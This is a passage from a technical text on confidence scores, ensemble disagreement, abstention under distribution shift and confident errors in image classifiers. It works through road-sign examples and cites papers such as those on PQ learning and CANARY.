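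They also proved that the two rates must be equal if the ensemble is calibrated in its votes. Take all the images on which 80% of the possible training runs output "yield" and 20% output "stop". If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these signs really are yield signs and 20% are stop signs. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. One randomly chosen network is wrong on a yield sign with probability 0.2 and on a stop sign with probability 0.8, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The two rates are equal for any other split of the votes too, and therefore for the whole set of images.

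The proof depends on calibration. If the votes stay the same but only 30% of these signs are yield signs, the disagreement rate is still 0.32, so the operator sees no change. The error rate, however, nearly doubles to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that relying on calibration makes the method circular. The method is meant to avoid labels, but checking calibration on new data requires them, and anyone who has labels can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, though they think calibration is a safe assumption for data like the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested an ensemble of 25 networks and found that calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when an operator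 would most want it.

They also show that the disagreement rate in the proof is just the error rate expected from the ensemble's own probabilities. The same theorem holds for a single network that samples its output from its softmax probabilities. The disagreement rate therefore measures total uncertainty and does not isolate the part due to gaps in training. The dissenting share in the speed limit example has the same weakness.

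The objection concerns the explanation more than the observation. In Kirsch and Gal's experiments, test error still rose almost linearly with predicted error, which they call intriguing and say the calibration measures do not explain. An engineer can use this as an empirical pattern that held for certain networks and images but may not hold for others.

The equality also applies to a rate over many images, not to single images. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that disagreement exceeds error on many images and falls below it on many others, and that these differences cancel out. A disagreement rate therefore reflects the component's condition more directly than a split vote on one sign does. Deterioration monitors such as D3M accordingly test disagreement over a stream of inputs.

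### What disagreement responds to

Ensemble members may not differ on exactly the hard inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that their disagreement can depend more on the training procedure than on what the data leave open. In the paper's smallest example, all the training images are of one type, and the label of a second type depends on a hidden fact that training never reveals. The true uncertainty about the second type stays at ln 2, or about 0.693, however many images of the first type the developers add, but one labelled example of the second type removes it. Similarly, more photographs of old signs would not reduce the uncertainty about the city's new one.

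Young proves that the members' disagreement can shrink to zero while this uncertainty stays at 0.693. The proof covers models trained across many tasks to predict directly from a set of examples, when training leads every run to the same predictor. For networks trained once on a fixed dataset until they fit it exactly, which is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, the variance among members in Young's simplified setting is

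$$\text{variance} = \alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star \rVert^2$$

Here α is the scale of the random starting weights, and P_N x⋆ is the part of the new input x⋆ that lies in directions the training inputs do not cover. The variance grows for inputs unlike the training data, as an engineer would want, but doubling α quadruples it without changing what the data determine. A threshold on disagreement is therefore not meaningful by itself, and developers have to use labelled images to count the errors on each side of it, as they do for the MSP.

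The other problem is that disagreement may add little information beyond each member's own uncertainty. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, measured the variance among five members on familiar and shifted images. The variance was higher on the shifted images, which had been the usual evidence for ensembles. But the difference almost disappeared when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. They advise caution about using disagreement to separate the sources of uncertainty, which the mutual information seemed to do in the speed limit example.

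### An ensemble or one larger network

Averaging does improve predictions. For the Brier score, the gain over the average member is exactly the variance among the members:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} B(p_m) - B(\bar p) = \operatorname{Var}(p_m)$$

If the sign with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 is a 30, the members' average Brier score is 0.980 and the ensemble's is 0.5, an improvement of 0.480. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on ensembles for climate forecasts, calls the guarantee that averaging the members' predictions does no worse than the average member perhaps the most important property of deep ensembles.

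Abe and colleagues asked whether a single larger network would bring the same gain. An ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets and a single wider ResNet both reached a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10. They also improved predictions on mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their gains. Ensembles that mixed architectures followed the same pattern on shifted data as single networks of equal accuracy. Abe and colleagues found only practical reasons to prefer an ensemble to a well-chosen larger network, though they concede that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

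Practical considerations can favour ensembles. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that, given a large enough budget, several thinner networks outperform one wide network of the same total size. Later work has not settled the question. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still says that ensembles are widely regarded as the empirical state of the art for uncertainty estimation, while *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) repeats the caution of Abe and colleagues. Averaging also improved the ranking of outputs in the tests by Rabanser and Papernot. The evidence for averaging is therefore stronger than the evidence for treating disagreement as a separate state, and an engineer with an ensemble should test whether its disagreement catches errors that the MSP of the averaged output misses.

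### The cost at run time

An ensemble of five needs five training runs, five stored sets of weights, and five forward passes per image. Pai's taxiing system collects twelve images per sign, so five members would need 60 passes where one network needs 12. A car can run the members one after another, which takes five times as long, or at the same time, which takes five times the hardware.

Some methods need less computation because they reuse one trained network instead of training several. Monte Carlo dropout still requires several passes, each with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. *One Model, Two Precisions* compares a network with copies whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. But copies of one network start from the same learned weights, so one would expect them to share even more errors than separately trained members do.

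Running the extra members only when the first network's MSP is low would also reduce computation. But the car would then skip the comparison for every sign that the first network misreads with high confidence, including any that another member would have read correctly.

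## Confidence and abstention under distribution shift

All the error rates so far, for one network or for five, were measured on labelled images of the same kind as those the network then classified. On the road, the images change. This distribution shift threatens the stability condition because the error rate inside the accepted state can rise while the car can count only acceptances and rejections, not errors.

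### Three ways the data can change

The joint probability of an input x and its right answer y can be written in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Under *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. When a foggy autumn follows a clear summer, the car's camera records far more grey, low-contrast images, but the correct label for an 80 sign in fog is still 80.

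Under *label shift*, P(y) changes, but the signs of each class look the same as before. For example, a car that moves from motorways into a city meets more stop signs. In the earlier example, stop signs made up 2% of all signs and had an accepted-error rate of 10%, compared with about 0.8% for other signs. If stop signs rise to 20% of all signs, the overall accepted-error rate rises from 1% to about 2.7%, although the classifier reads each type of sign as well as before.

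Under *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes. For example, the sign that ends a local speed limit restores the national limit. If the law lowers the national limit from 100 to 80 km/h, a classifier already trained to output the permitted speed is wrong on every such sign. Its confidence scores stay the same because the images have not changed.

The city's new type of sign is another case, because none of the available classes is correct for it. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) tests such inputs separately, as "semantic shift". Real shifts also combine several changes. In the chest X-ray data that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the scanner, the patient population and the frequency of disease changed together.

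### Why an old threshold stops fitting

Suppose a classifier only has to tell 30 signs from 80 signs, which are equally common, and reduces each image to one number u. It outputs "80" if u is positive and "30" if u is negative. In clear weather, u follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 1.645 for 80 signs and on −1.645 for 30 signs. About 5% of signs then fall on the wrong side of zero. The probability that the output is right, given u, is

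$$c(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2 \cdot 1.645\,|u|}}$$

A perfectly calibrated network would output this value as its MSP. To reach an MSP of 0.9, an image needs a u of at least 0.67 in either direction.

Now fog reduces the contrast, so the two centres move in to 0.84 and −0.84 while the scatter stays the same. The correct formula would now contain 0.84 instead of 1.645, but the network's weights are fixed, so it still uses 1.645. An image with u = 0.67 still receives an MSP of 0.9, but only 75% of outputs with that score are right. Outputs with an MSP of 0.99 are right 91% of the time. The average MSP falls from 0.95 to about 0.89 because more images lie near zero, but accuracy falls further, from 95% to 80%.

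The correct answer for each image stayed the same, so this is covariate shift. But the relation between the confidence score and the probability of being correct changed, and the abstention threshold depends on that relation.

The invented sign classifier from the earlier sections shows the effect on abstention. Suppose that 2,000 of its 10,000 outputs are wrong after a shift and that the threshold stays at 0.9.

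| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 2,000 |
| Accepted outputs | 8,700 | 7,300 |
| Accepted errors | 100 | 900 |
| Rejected outputs | 1,300 | 2,700 |
| Rejected errors | 400 | 1,100 |
| Selective risk | 1.15% | 12.3% |
| Accepted-error rate | 1% | 9% |
| Share of errors rejected | 80% | 55% |

Under distribution shift, the abstention rate rises from 13% to 27%, while the probability of an accepted error rises ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.09. By the AND rule, this is the probability of a wrong output, which rises from 0.05 to 0.2, times the probability that a wrong output passes the threshold, which rises from 0.2 to 0.45. If the check had not also become worse at catching errors, accepted errors would have risen only fourfold.

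The error rate rises inside every confidence band:

| MSP | Outputs before | Error rate before | Outputs after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 400 | 45% | 800 | 52.5% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 400 | 30% | 800 | 42.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 500 | 20% | 1,100 | 30.9% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 8,700 | 1.15% | 7,300 | 12.3% |

If the average MSP stays the same in the three lower bands and falls from 0.99 to 0.98 in the top one, the ECE rises from 1.1% to 12.3%.

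Rejected outputs are still wrong more often than accepted ones, at 41% compared with 12.3%. But the states are not stable, since the selective risk has risen from 1.15% to 12.3%. An analyst who updates only the coverage, which the car can count, would multiply the new coverage of 0.73 by the old selective risk and get an accepted-error rate of 0.84%. This is slightly lower than the rate before the shift, although the true rate is now more than ten times the calculated one.

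### Calibration measured under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods under shift in 2019. As Doku summarises it, methods that looked reasonable on familiar data could fail badly once the data shifted, and ensembles were often among the most robust. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues re-examined neural network calibration and found that it still worsened under shift, but less so in the newest model families.

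Much of this early evidence came from artificial corruptions, such as noise or blur added to standard photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues note that such findings do not always carry over to natural shifts, so they tested their 420 models on eight of these, including new hospitals' scanners, different tissue stains, and wildlife cameras in other places. Ensembles improved calibration on both the familiar and the shifted data, regardless of the calibration method. The best results came from ensembles of models that started from a foundation model, with each member calibrated before averaging.

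For a single model, the most effective measure was to add a few irrelevant images, such as photographs of textures, to the labelled images used for calibration. A texture belongs to none of the classes, so with temperature scaling these images should raise the temperature and lower every score. That would explain why, as Roschewitz and colleagues report, better calibration under shift often means worse calibration on familiar data. With a fixed threshold, lower scores would also mean more rejections in clear weather. Recent methods designed specifically for shift did not necessarily do better than simpler ones.

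Better average calibration does not determine how well a score ranks errors. Rabanser and Papernot measured ranking quality on CIFAR-10 photographs with increasingly severe artificial corruptions and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, the accuracy of accepted outputs fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve, so abstention became less effective at separating out the easy inputs. The paper plots this trend without reporting numerical values, and it recommends combining abstention with a more robust ranking or a check for shift.

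Changing the score can recover some of the loss. *Know When to Abstain* compared scores on several shifted versions of ImageNet, including drawings and photographs of objects in unusual positions. Its proposed scores, which combine distance from the training data with information in the logits, gave the best balance of selective risk and coverage. However, Gogulapati found that a distance term worsened the ranking on unshifted CIFAR-10 images. A team would therefore need to test such a score on both familiar and shifted images. Even with a better ranking, setting the threshold requires an error rate measured under the new conditions.

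### Correcting the threshold for new conditions

If an engineer knows how common each kind of input has become, the old labels can still be useful. The density ratio w(x) is the probability of an input in operation divided by its probability in the labelled set. Under covariate shift, weighting every labelled image by this ratio gives the new selective risk:

$$R_Q = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,\ell(X)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,g(X)]}$$

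Here P is the labelled distribution, Q is the one in operation, and ℓ and g mark wrong and accepted outputs as before.

In the earlier table of day and night driving, 10% of the signs came from night. Suppose that share rises to 50%. Each night image then has a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of 0.56. The accepted-error rate rises from 1% to 2.3%, and coverage falls from 87% to 62%. Most of the new error estimate comes from 40 accepted errors at night, each counted five times.

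*Certify or Refuse* (2026), which aims to certify selective risk in this way, assumes that the ratio never exceeds a known limit. If the labelled set contained no night images, the ratio would be infinite and weighting could not make up for the missing images. The night images in operation must also be like the labelled ones, with the same roads lit in the same way.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured how such corrections affect errors and coverage, using a classifier that sorts short user requests by purpose and should abstain on requests outside its scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, 24.7% of the outputs accepted at the old threshold were wrong. Reweighting with the exact new shares lowered this to 6.5% but left coverage at only 45.5%. With estimated shares instead of exact ones, the classifier accepted more outputs and made more errors.

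The same paper then tested concept shift by changing the right answers for some inputs while leaving the inputs themselves unchanged. Every density ratio stays at 1, so reweighting has no effect. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels reduced the selective risk to 8.7%, but only by roughly halving coverage. At a severity of 10%, the recalibrated rule abstained on every input. These results are for text requests, and the proportions may differ for road signs.

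### Confidence when the evidence shrinks

When a camera drops frames, a classifier has less evidence about the same scene. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence falls when it has fewer frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that accepts images and text, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence in each answer. It usually received 15 to 18 frames per video, but only 6 in a second run.

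| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.818 | 0.786 |
| Median stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

A confidence score should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames. When two thirds of the frames were removed, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and average confidence fell by 3.2. Ortiz nevertheless concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect how much evidence it has, because the median confidence did not move. Ortiz concedes that videos can be repetitive, so removing two thirds of the frames need not remove two thirds of the useful information. The accepted state was stable in this test, since its error rate hardly changed and accepted errors went from 18 to 15.

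Two other results from the study better support Ortiz's worry. The first uses the largest probability that the model assigns to any of the five answer letters, a score closer to the MSP. When the model saw only frames from the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average score fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With frames from only the second half, accuracy fell to 78.7% and the average score did not fall.

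Second, errors changed differently for the two kinds of question. Among 100 questions about what is visible in the video, the model answered 81 above the threshold in both runs, but accepted errors rose from 6 to 11. Among the 200 questions about causes and the order of events, coverage fell and accepted errors dropped from 12 to 4. The steady average of about 9% therefore hid two opposite changes, although counts this small could partly reflect chance. An analyst who used a separate basic event for each kind of question would have had a rate that was too low for the first kind and too high for the second.

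### When abstaining more still helps

After a shift, an operator may not know the selective risk but may still hope to lower it by raising the threshold. This works at every threshold exactly when the scores contain none of Doku's inversion zones. If c(X) is the score, that means for all a < b

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid a \le c(X) < b) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{right} \mid c(X) \ge b)$$

A simpler and stricter condition is that the component is always at least as likely to be right on an input with a higher score. This implies the first condition, but the first does not imply it, because averaging over a band can hide inputs ranked in the wrong order. Developers can test both on labelled data by computing the rank correlation between score and correctness and comparing accuracy across bands.

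The sign classifier still passes this test on its four bands after the shift. A threshold of 0.9 lowers the selective risk from 20% to 12.3%, which is still more than ten times the risk in the fault tree. Doku's conditions concern only whether risk rises or falls with the threshold, not the level it reaches.

Doku separates two sources of error to explain why the conditions fail. *Structural* uncertainty comes from too little data about a stable pattern, such as a sign type with few training images. *Contextual* uncertainty comes from a change in circumstances that the inputs don't capture. The main test used 100,000 film ratings and took the number of earlier ratings for a user and a film as the confidence score. For new users, the typical error (root mean squared error) fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points as the system withheld more of its least certain predictions, up to 25%.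 When the system instead had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 at 10% abstention, then rose to 1.035 at 25%, worse than with no abstention. These users and films had plenty of old ratings, but tastes had changed.

Doku then tried to repair the rule by resetting its thresholds on the most recent 5,000 ratings. This did not help, because new thresholds cannot correct a score that ranks predictions in the wrong order. An ensemble of five models did better. Its error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with only one small reversal. The evidence of failure under drift comes mainly from this one dataset, and a count of ratings is a cruder score than an MSP. The result is still a warning about any score that rises with familiarity, because a new law may change the meaning of the signs most familiar to a classifier.

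### What unlabelled images can guarantee

The binomial guarantee for a threshold assumed that the labelled images and the images in operation came from one distribution. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee without that assumption. Their setting, called PQ learning, has a training distribution P and an arbitrary new distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, and it outputs a two-class classifier h and a set S of inputs to accept. With high probability, two rates must add up to no more than a small number ε:

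$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S] \;+\; \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \ne f(x) \text{ and } x \in S] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Here f(x) is the right answer. The first rate is the rejection rate under the old conditions, and the second is the accepted-error rate under the new ones. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that the definition includes the rejection rate because, without a limit on rejections, a classifier that always abstains would satisfy the guarantee.

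The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new, unlabelled ones.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such classifier.

The proof assumes that the true rule f belongs to the family. If h still made many errors on the new examples it accepts, f would be a classifier of the kind the search looks for, because f also fits the training examples. So when the search finds nothing more, few such errors can remain. The rejection rate on familiar data stays low because each classifier the search finds agrees with h there.

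This method can catch groups of errors that a threshold on single images misses. For example, h classifies the city's new signs as "no entry" with high confidence, but another classifier may fit all the training images equally well and classify these signs as something else. The search can find that classifier because it disagrees with h on many images, and the car would then reject the whole group. In a test on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case letters and mixed in capitals after training. A variant of the algorithm that uses no training labels to choose S rejected mostly capitals and classified the accepted letters with high accuracy.

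Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such guarantee is possible without the unlabelled images, even for very simple families of classifiers. For a car this is a timing problem, because images of a foggy autumn exist only once cars have driven through it. A fleet could upload its images each night and receive an updated rule the next morning, but the first day in the fog would have no guarantee. The guarantee also requires the right answer for each image to stay the same, so it does not cover a change in the law.

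The guarantee also needs a lot of data. With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, ε is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. Without shift, ε is roughly proportional to d/n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a family with d = 10 needs about 1,000 labelled examples to reach an ε of 1% without shift, and 100,000 with shift. Reaching an ε of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with shift takes 250 million. Deep networks have far larger values of d, and Rejectron assumes a procedure that can find the best classifier in the family, which nobody has for deep networks.

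If the best classifier in the family errs at a rate η under both distributions, no method can guarantee a combined rate much below the square root of η. For an η of 1%, that limit is on the order of 10%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a newer algorithm that filters a trained classifier's inputs. Its bound on the accepted-error rate multiplies the classifier's training error by a factor R, so the guarantee can allow a large error rate even when the training error is small.

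### The price in coverage

PQ learning limits rejections on the old data only. On the new data, the rejection rate can be higher by as much as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs:

$$\text{rej}_Q \;\le\; \text{rej}_P + \lVert P - Q \rVert_{TV}$$

If 30% of the images in operation show a kind of fog that never occurred in training and the rest are distributed as in training, the distance is 0.3, and the car may have to reject nearly a third of all signs. If the two distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the car may have to reject every sign. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) points out that no algorithm can guarantee a low rejection rate on Q in general, because Q may be nothing like P.

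*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) returns to Chow's fixed penalty for each rejection instead of limiting two rates separately. The learner then does not need to determine whether a given image came from the old or the new distribution, which is impossible where the two overlap. But an engineer must again set the penalty.

PQ learning can also reject some groups far more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore advise against it when the training data underrepresent some people, and recommend collecting more varied data instead.

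A self-driving car makes a series of decisions, and a mistake in one affects what it sees next. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend PQ learning to such sequences. Their learner has recordings of an expert's actions in a training environment but only the expert's observations in a new one, like dashcam footage without the steering commands. It compares the learned driving policy with a small set of others that fit the training recordings equally well, and stops as soon as any of them would act differently. If each moment were treated as a separate PQ problem, the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the journey's length. Checking whole stretches of the journey at once avoids this growth.

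Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry, sunny roads that pulls over when it meets a blizzard. Their guarantee counts only the losses up to the point where the car stops. The fault tree therefore needs a separate branch, alongside the other rejections, for the danger to the car while it stands at the roadside.

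## Confident errors

A *confident error* is a wrong output whose score reaches the threshold, so the system accepts it. In the invented example of a distribution shift, the sign classifier accepted 900 wrong outputs out of 10,000. Whether an error is confident depends on the threshold. A stop sign misread with an MSP of 0.93 is a confident error at a threshold of 0.9 and a rejected error at 0.95. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call errors that a model makes with high confidence "unknown unknowns" and those it makes with low confidence "known unknowns".

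### What a higher threshold can remove

If s is the score, the rate of confident errors at a threshold t is the accepted-error rate:

$$e(t) = \Pr(\text{output wrong and } s \ge t)$$

Raising t never increases this rate, which reaches zero once t is above the highest score of any wrong output. Abstention can eliminate confident errors without rejecting every output only if some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one. Otherwise, eliminating confident errors reduces coverage to zero.

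*CropCop* (2026) reports such a threshold sweep for a 120-class plant-health classifier compressed to low-precision numbers. On the test images, 82 wrong outputs had an MSP above 0.95, 18 had one above 0.99 and none had one above 0.999, so a threshold of 0.999 would have removed every confident error in this test set. The true rate of errors above 0.999 may still not be zero, and the paper notes that its calibration figures apply only to images from the same source.

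Even a well-calibrated classifier should make some confident errors. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out that about 1 − t of the outputs sampled right at the threshold t should be wrong. Before the shift, the sign classifier's scores predicted 87 confident errors and there were 100, so most were expected. After the shift, the average MSP of the 7,300 accepted outputs was 0.98, which predicts 146 errors, but there were 900. Several other causes could explain the remaining 754.

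### Inputs far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of classifier becomes more confident as inputs move far enough from the training data, although one would hope for the opposite. A ReLU is the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is *piecewise affine*, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

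Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The scaled input moves outward along a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are the region's weights and constant for that class. The logits grow at different rates, so the gap between the largest and the others grows in proportion to α, and the MSP approaches 1. Suppose the three logits of a sign classifier grow by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for each unit of α and the constants are zero. The MSP is 0.67 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

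The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which would hardly ever happen in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling does not help, because at a temperature of 2 an input only has to be twice as far away to reach the same MSP. A threshold does not help either, because these inputs pass it. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points. Far from those points, such a network gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K.

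Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a camera image can move outward, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. The effect still appears in them. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by the smallest factor that produced an MSP of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, 98.7% to 99.9% of the images still had an MSP above 95%, depending on the training data.

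The more useful test for safety work used ordinary photographs from other collections. The threshold in the table below accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. House numbers belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so every house-number image the threshold accepts is a confident error. The last two columns are for a network trained with ACET, a method that adds noise images to the training set, searches near each one for the version with the highest confidence, and penalises that confidence.

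| Input | Average MSP, normal training | Accepted | Average MSP, ACET | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 95% | 0.948 | 95% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 78.3% | 0.263 | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 71.5% | 0.764 | 71.1% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 81.8% | 0.100 | 0% |

The average MSP fell on unfamiliar images, but not by enough for a threshold to separate them reliably from familiar ones. ACET solved this problem for noise, and mostly for house numbers, without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10. It made no difference for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look like those in CIFAR-10 but show different kinds of objects. A new type of road sign is more like a CIFAR-100 photograph than like noise, so ACET may not help with it.

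### Regions the classifier learned wrongly

Confident errors also occur close to the training data. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the training images show black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so a classifier can reach a low loss by using colour and ignoring noses and whiskers. It then labels an ordinary image of a white dog as a cat with high confidence, because the training set contains no white dogs.

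In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of abstention in such cases. They used five datasets in which a feature irrelevant to the task usually accompanies the right answer. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

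Abstention improved the average accuracy of accepted outputs on all five datasets, but its effect on the group with the lowest accuracy varied. In celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the misleading feature was gender, that group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. On a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of all inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the lowest-accuracy group and from 77% to 95% in the second-lowest.

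To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each output a margin. With two classes, an output with an MSP of p has the confidence

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the margin is c if the output is right and −c if it is wrong. An MSP of 0.88 corresponds to c = 1. A threshold of 0.88 therefore accepts outputs with a margin of at least 1, all of them right, and outputs with a margin of −1 or less, all of them wrong. Suppose the margins in one group follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is right on 84% of this group, and on 96% of the outputs it accepts. In a second group, the mean is −0.5. The classifier is right on 31% of the group and on only 18% of the accepted outputs. If margins are normally distributed, abstention helps every group in which the classifier is right more than half the time and harms every group in which it is wrong more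 than half the time.

The remedy that worked was to make the classifier about equally accurate on every group before allowing it to abstain. Jones and colleagues did this with a training method that concentrates on the group where the classifier performs worst, and abstention then improved accuracy in all groups. But the method requires developers to know the groups during training, and developers who had collected only black dogs would probably not think to list white dogs as a group.

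Mislabelled training data has a similar effect. If the people who label the images always mistake a rare sign for "no entry", the training loss is lowest when the network gives that sign a high probability of being "no entry". If they also label the test images, these errors count as correct, so the measured accepted-error rate does not include them.

Errors from biased data tend to occur in clusters. For example, a classifier may label all white dogs as cats. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this clustering to search for confident errors. Their method takes the outputs that a classifier has confidently assigned to one critical class and groups those with similar features and scores. A person then gives the correct label for one output at a time. After trying each group once, the method prioritises groups in which it has found many errors, but it also returns to groups that it has hardly explored.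 The search works only if the recorded features can distinguish the white dogs from the cats. Because a person must supply the labels, developers can use the method only on stored images.

### Inputs that look typical of the wrong class

A new input can still closely resemble the training images of some class. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish inputs that belong to no known class from familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when all the training images were taken in summer. They also argue that developers should judge a monitor by whether it detects wrong outputs, since an input's familiarity does not determine whether it is safe. An attacker can also modify an input so that the model fails on it with high confidence.

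The classifier makes a confident error when it labels the city's new sign "no entry" with an MSP of 0.97. A possible defence is to compare the new image with real "no entry" signs in more detail than the MSP allows. Shin and Kim (2026) developed such a method, CANARY, in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*.

### Adding a distance to the MSP

The last layer of an image classifier calculates the logits from a list of numbers called features. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has 768 features. The MSP compresses them into a single number. If the features change by a small amount δ, the MSP changes by about

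$$\Delta s \approx g \cdot \delta$$

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the MSP rises fastest. Any small change at right angles to g leaves the MSP practically as it was, and in a space of 768 dimensions these directions fill 767. In a simpler case, with two features h₁ and h₂ and the logits h₁ and 0, the MSP depends on h₁ only. Two images with very different values of h₂ then have the same MSP.

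The figure of 767 out of 768 is weaker evidence against the MSP than it looks. It applies to every smooth single-number score, including CANARY's own combined score. Also, g changes from image to image, so a direction that has no effect on the MSP of one image may affect that of another. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the argument is local. It shows only that a signal which adds to the MSP must vary in some of the other directions, and they ran experiments to find out which.

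Distances between feature vectors were poor scores on their own. For ViT-B/16, ranking outputs by their distance to the nearest training images gave an average AUROC of 0.49 on shifted images, no better than chance, while the MSP reached 0.85. Distances that reflect how far apart the classes are did better, but combining them with the MSP barely improved on the MSP alone. Shin and Kim attribute this to training, which they say already puts this information into the logits. Distances in the remaining directions still improved the combined score, provided that they were measured to training images of the predicted class.

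CANARY therefore works in four steps:

1. Collect the features of all training images that the classifier gets right. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them. For ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 dimensions.
2. For a new image, measure the distance in these dimensions to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the MSP into percentiles among correct outputs on a validation set, a set of labelled images kept out of training. Call the results s_r and s_m, both between 0 and 1, with a low value marking an unusual distance or an unusually low MSP.
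4. Combine the two:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

The weight w comes from the same labelled images, which include no shifted ones. It was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network whose MSP ranks errors less well. If an output has a higher MSP than 60% of correct outputs but a larger distance than 99% of them, a weight of 0.95 gives it the same combined score as an output with a typical distance and an MSP at the 49th percentile. At a weight of 0.70, the equivalent MSP is at the 11th percentile. Even an extreme distance therefore has only a modest effect for ViT-B/16, the stronger network.

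### The test on 385 shifted conditions

Shin and Kim tested five networks that classify ImageNet photographs, each under 77 conditions, for a total of 385 combinations. Seventy-five of the conditions are artificial corruptions (15 types at five levels of severity). The other two are a set of photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers and a set of drawings and other renditions of the objects. Their main measure is the excess AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the area that a perfect ranking would give at the same accuracy.

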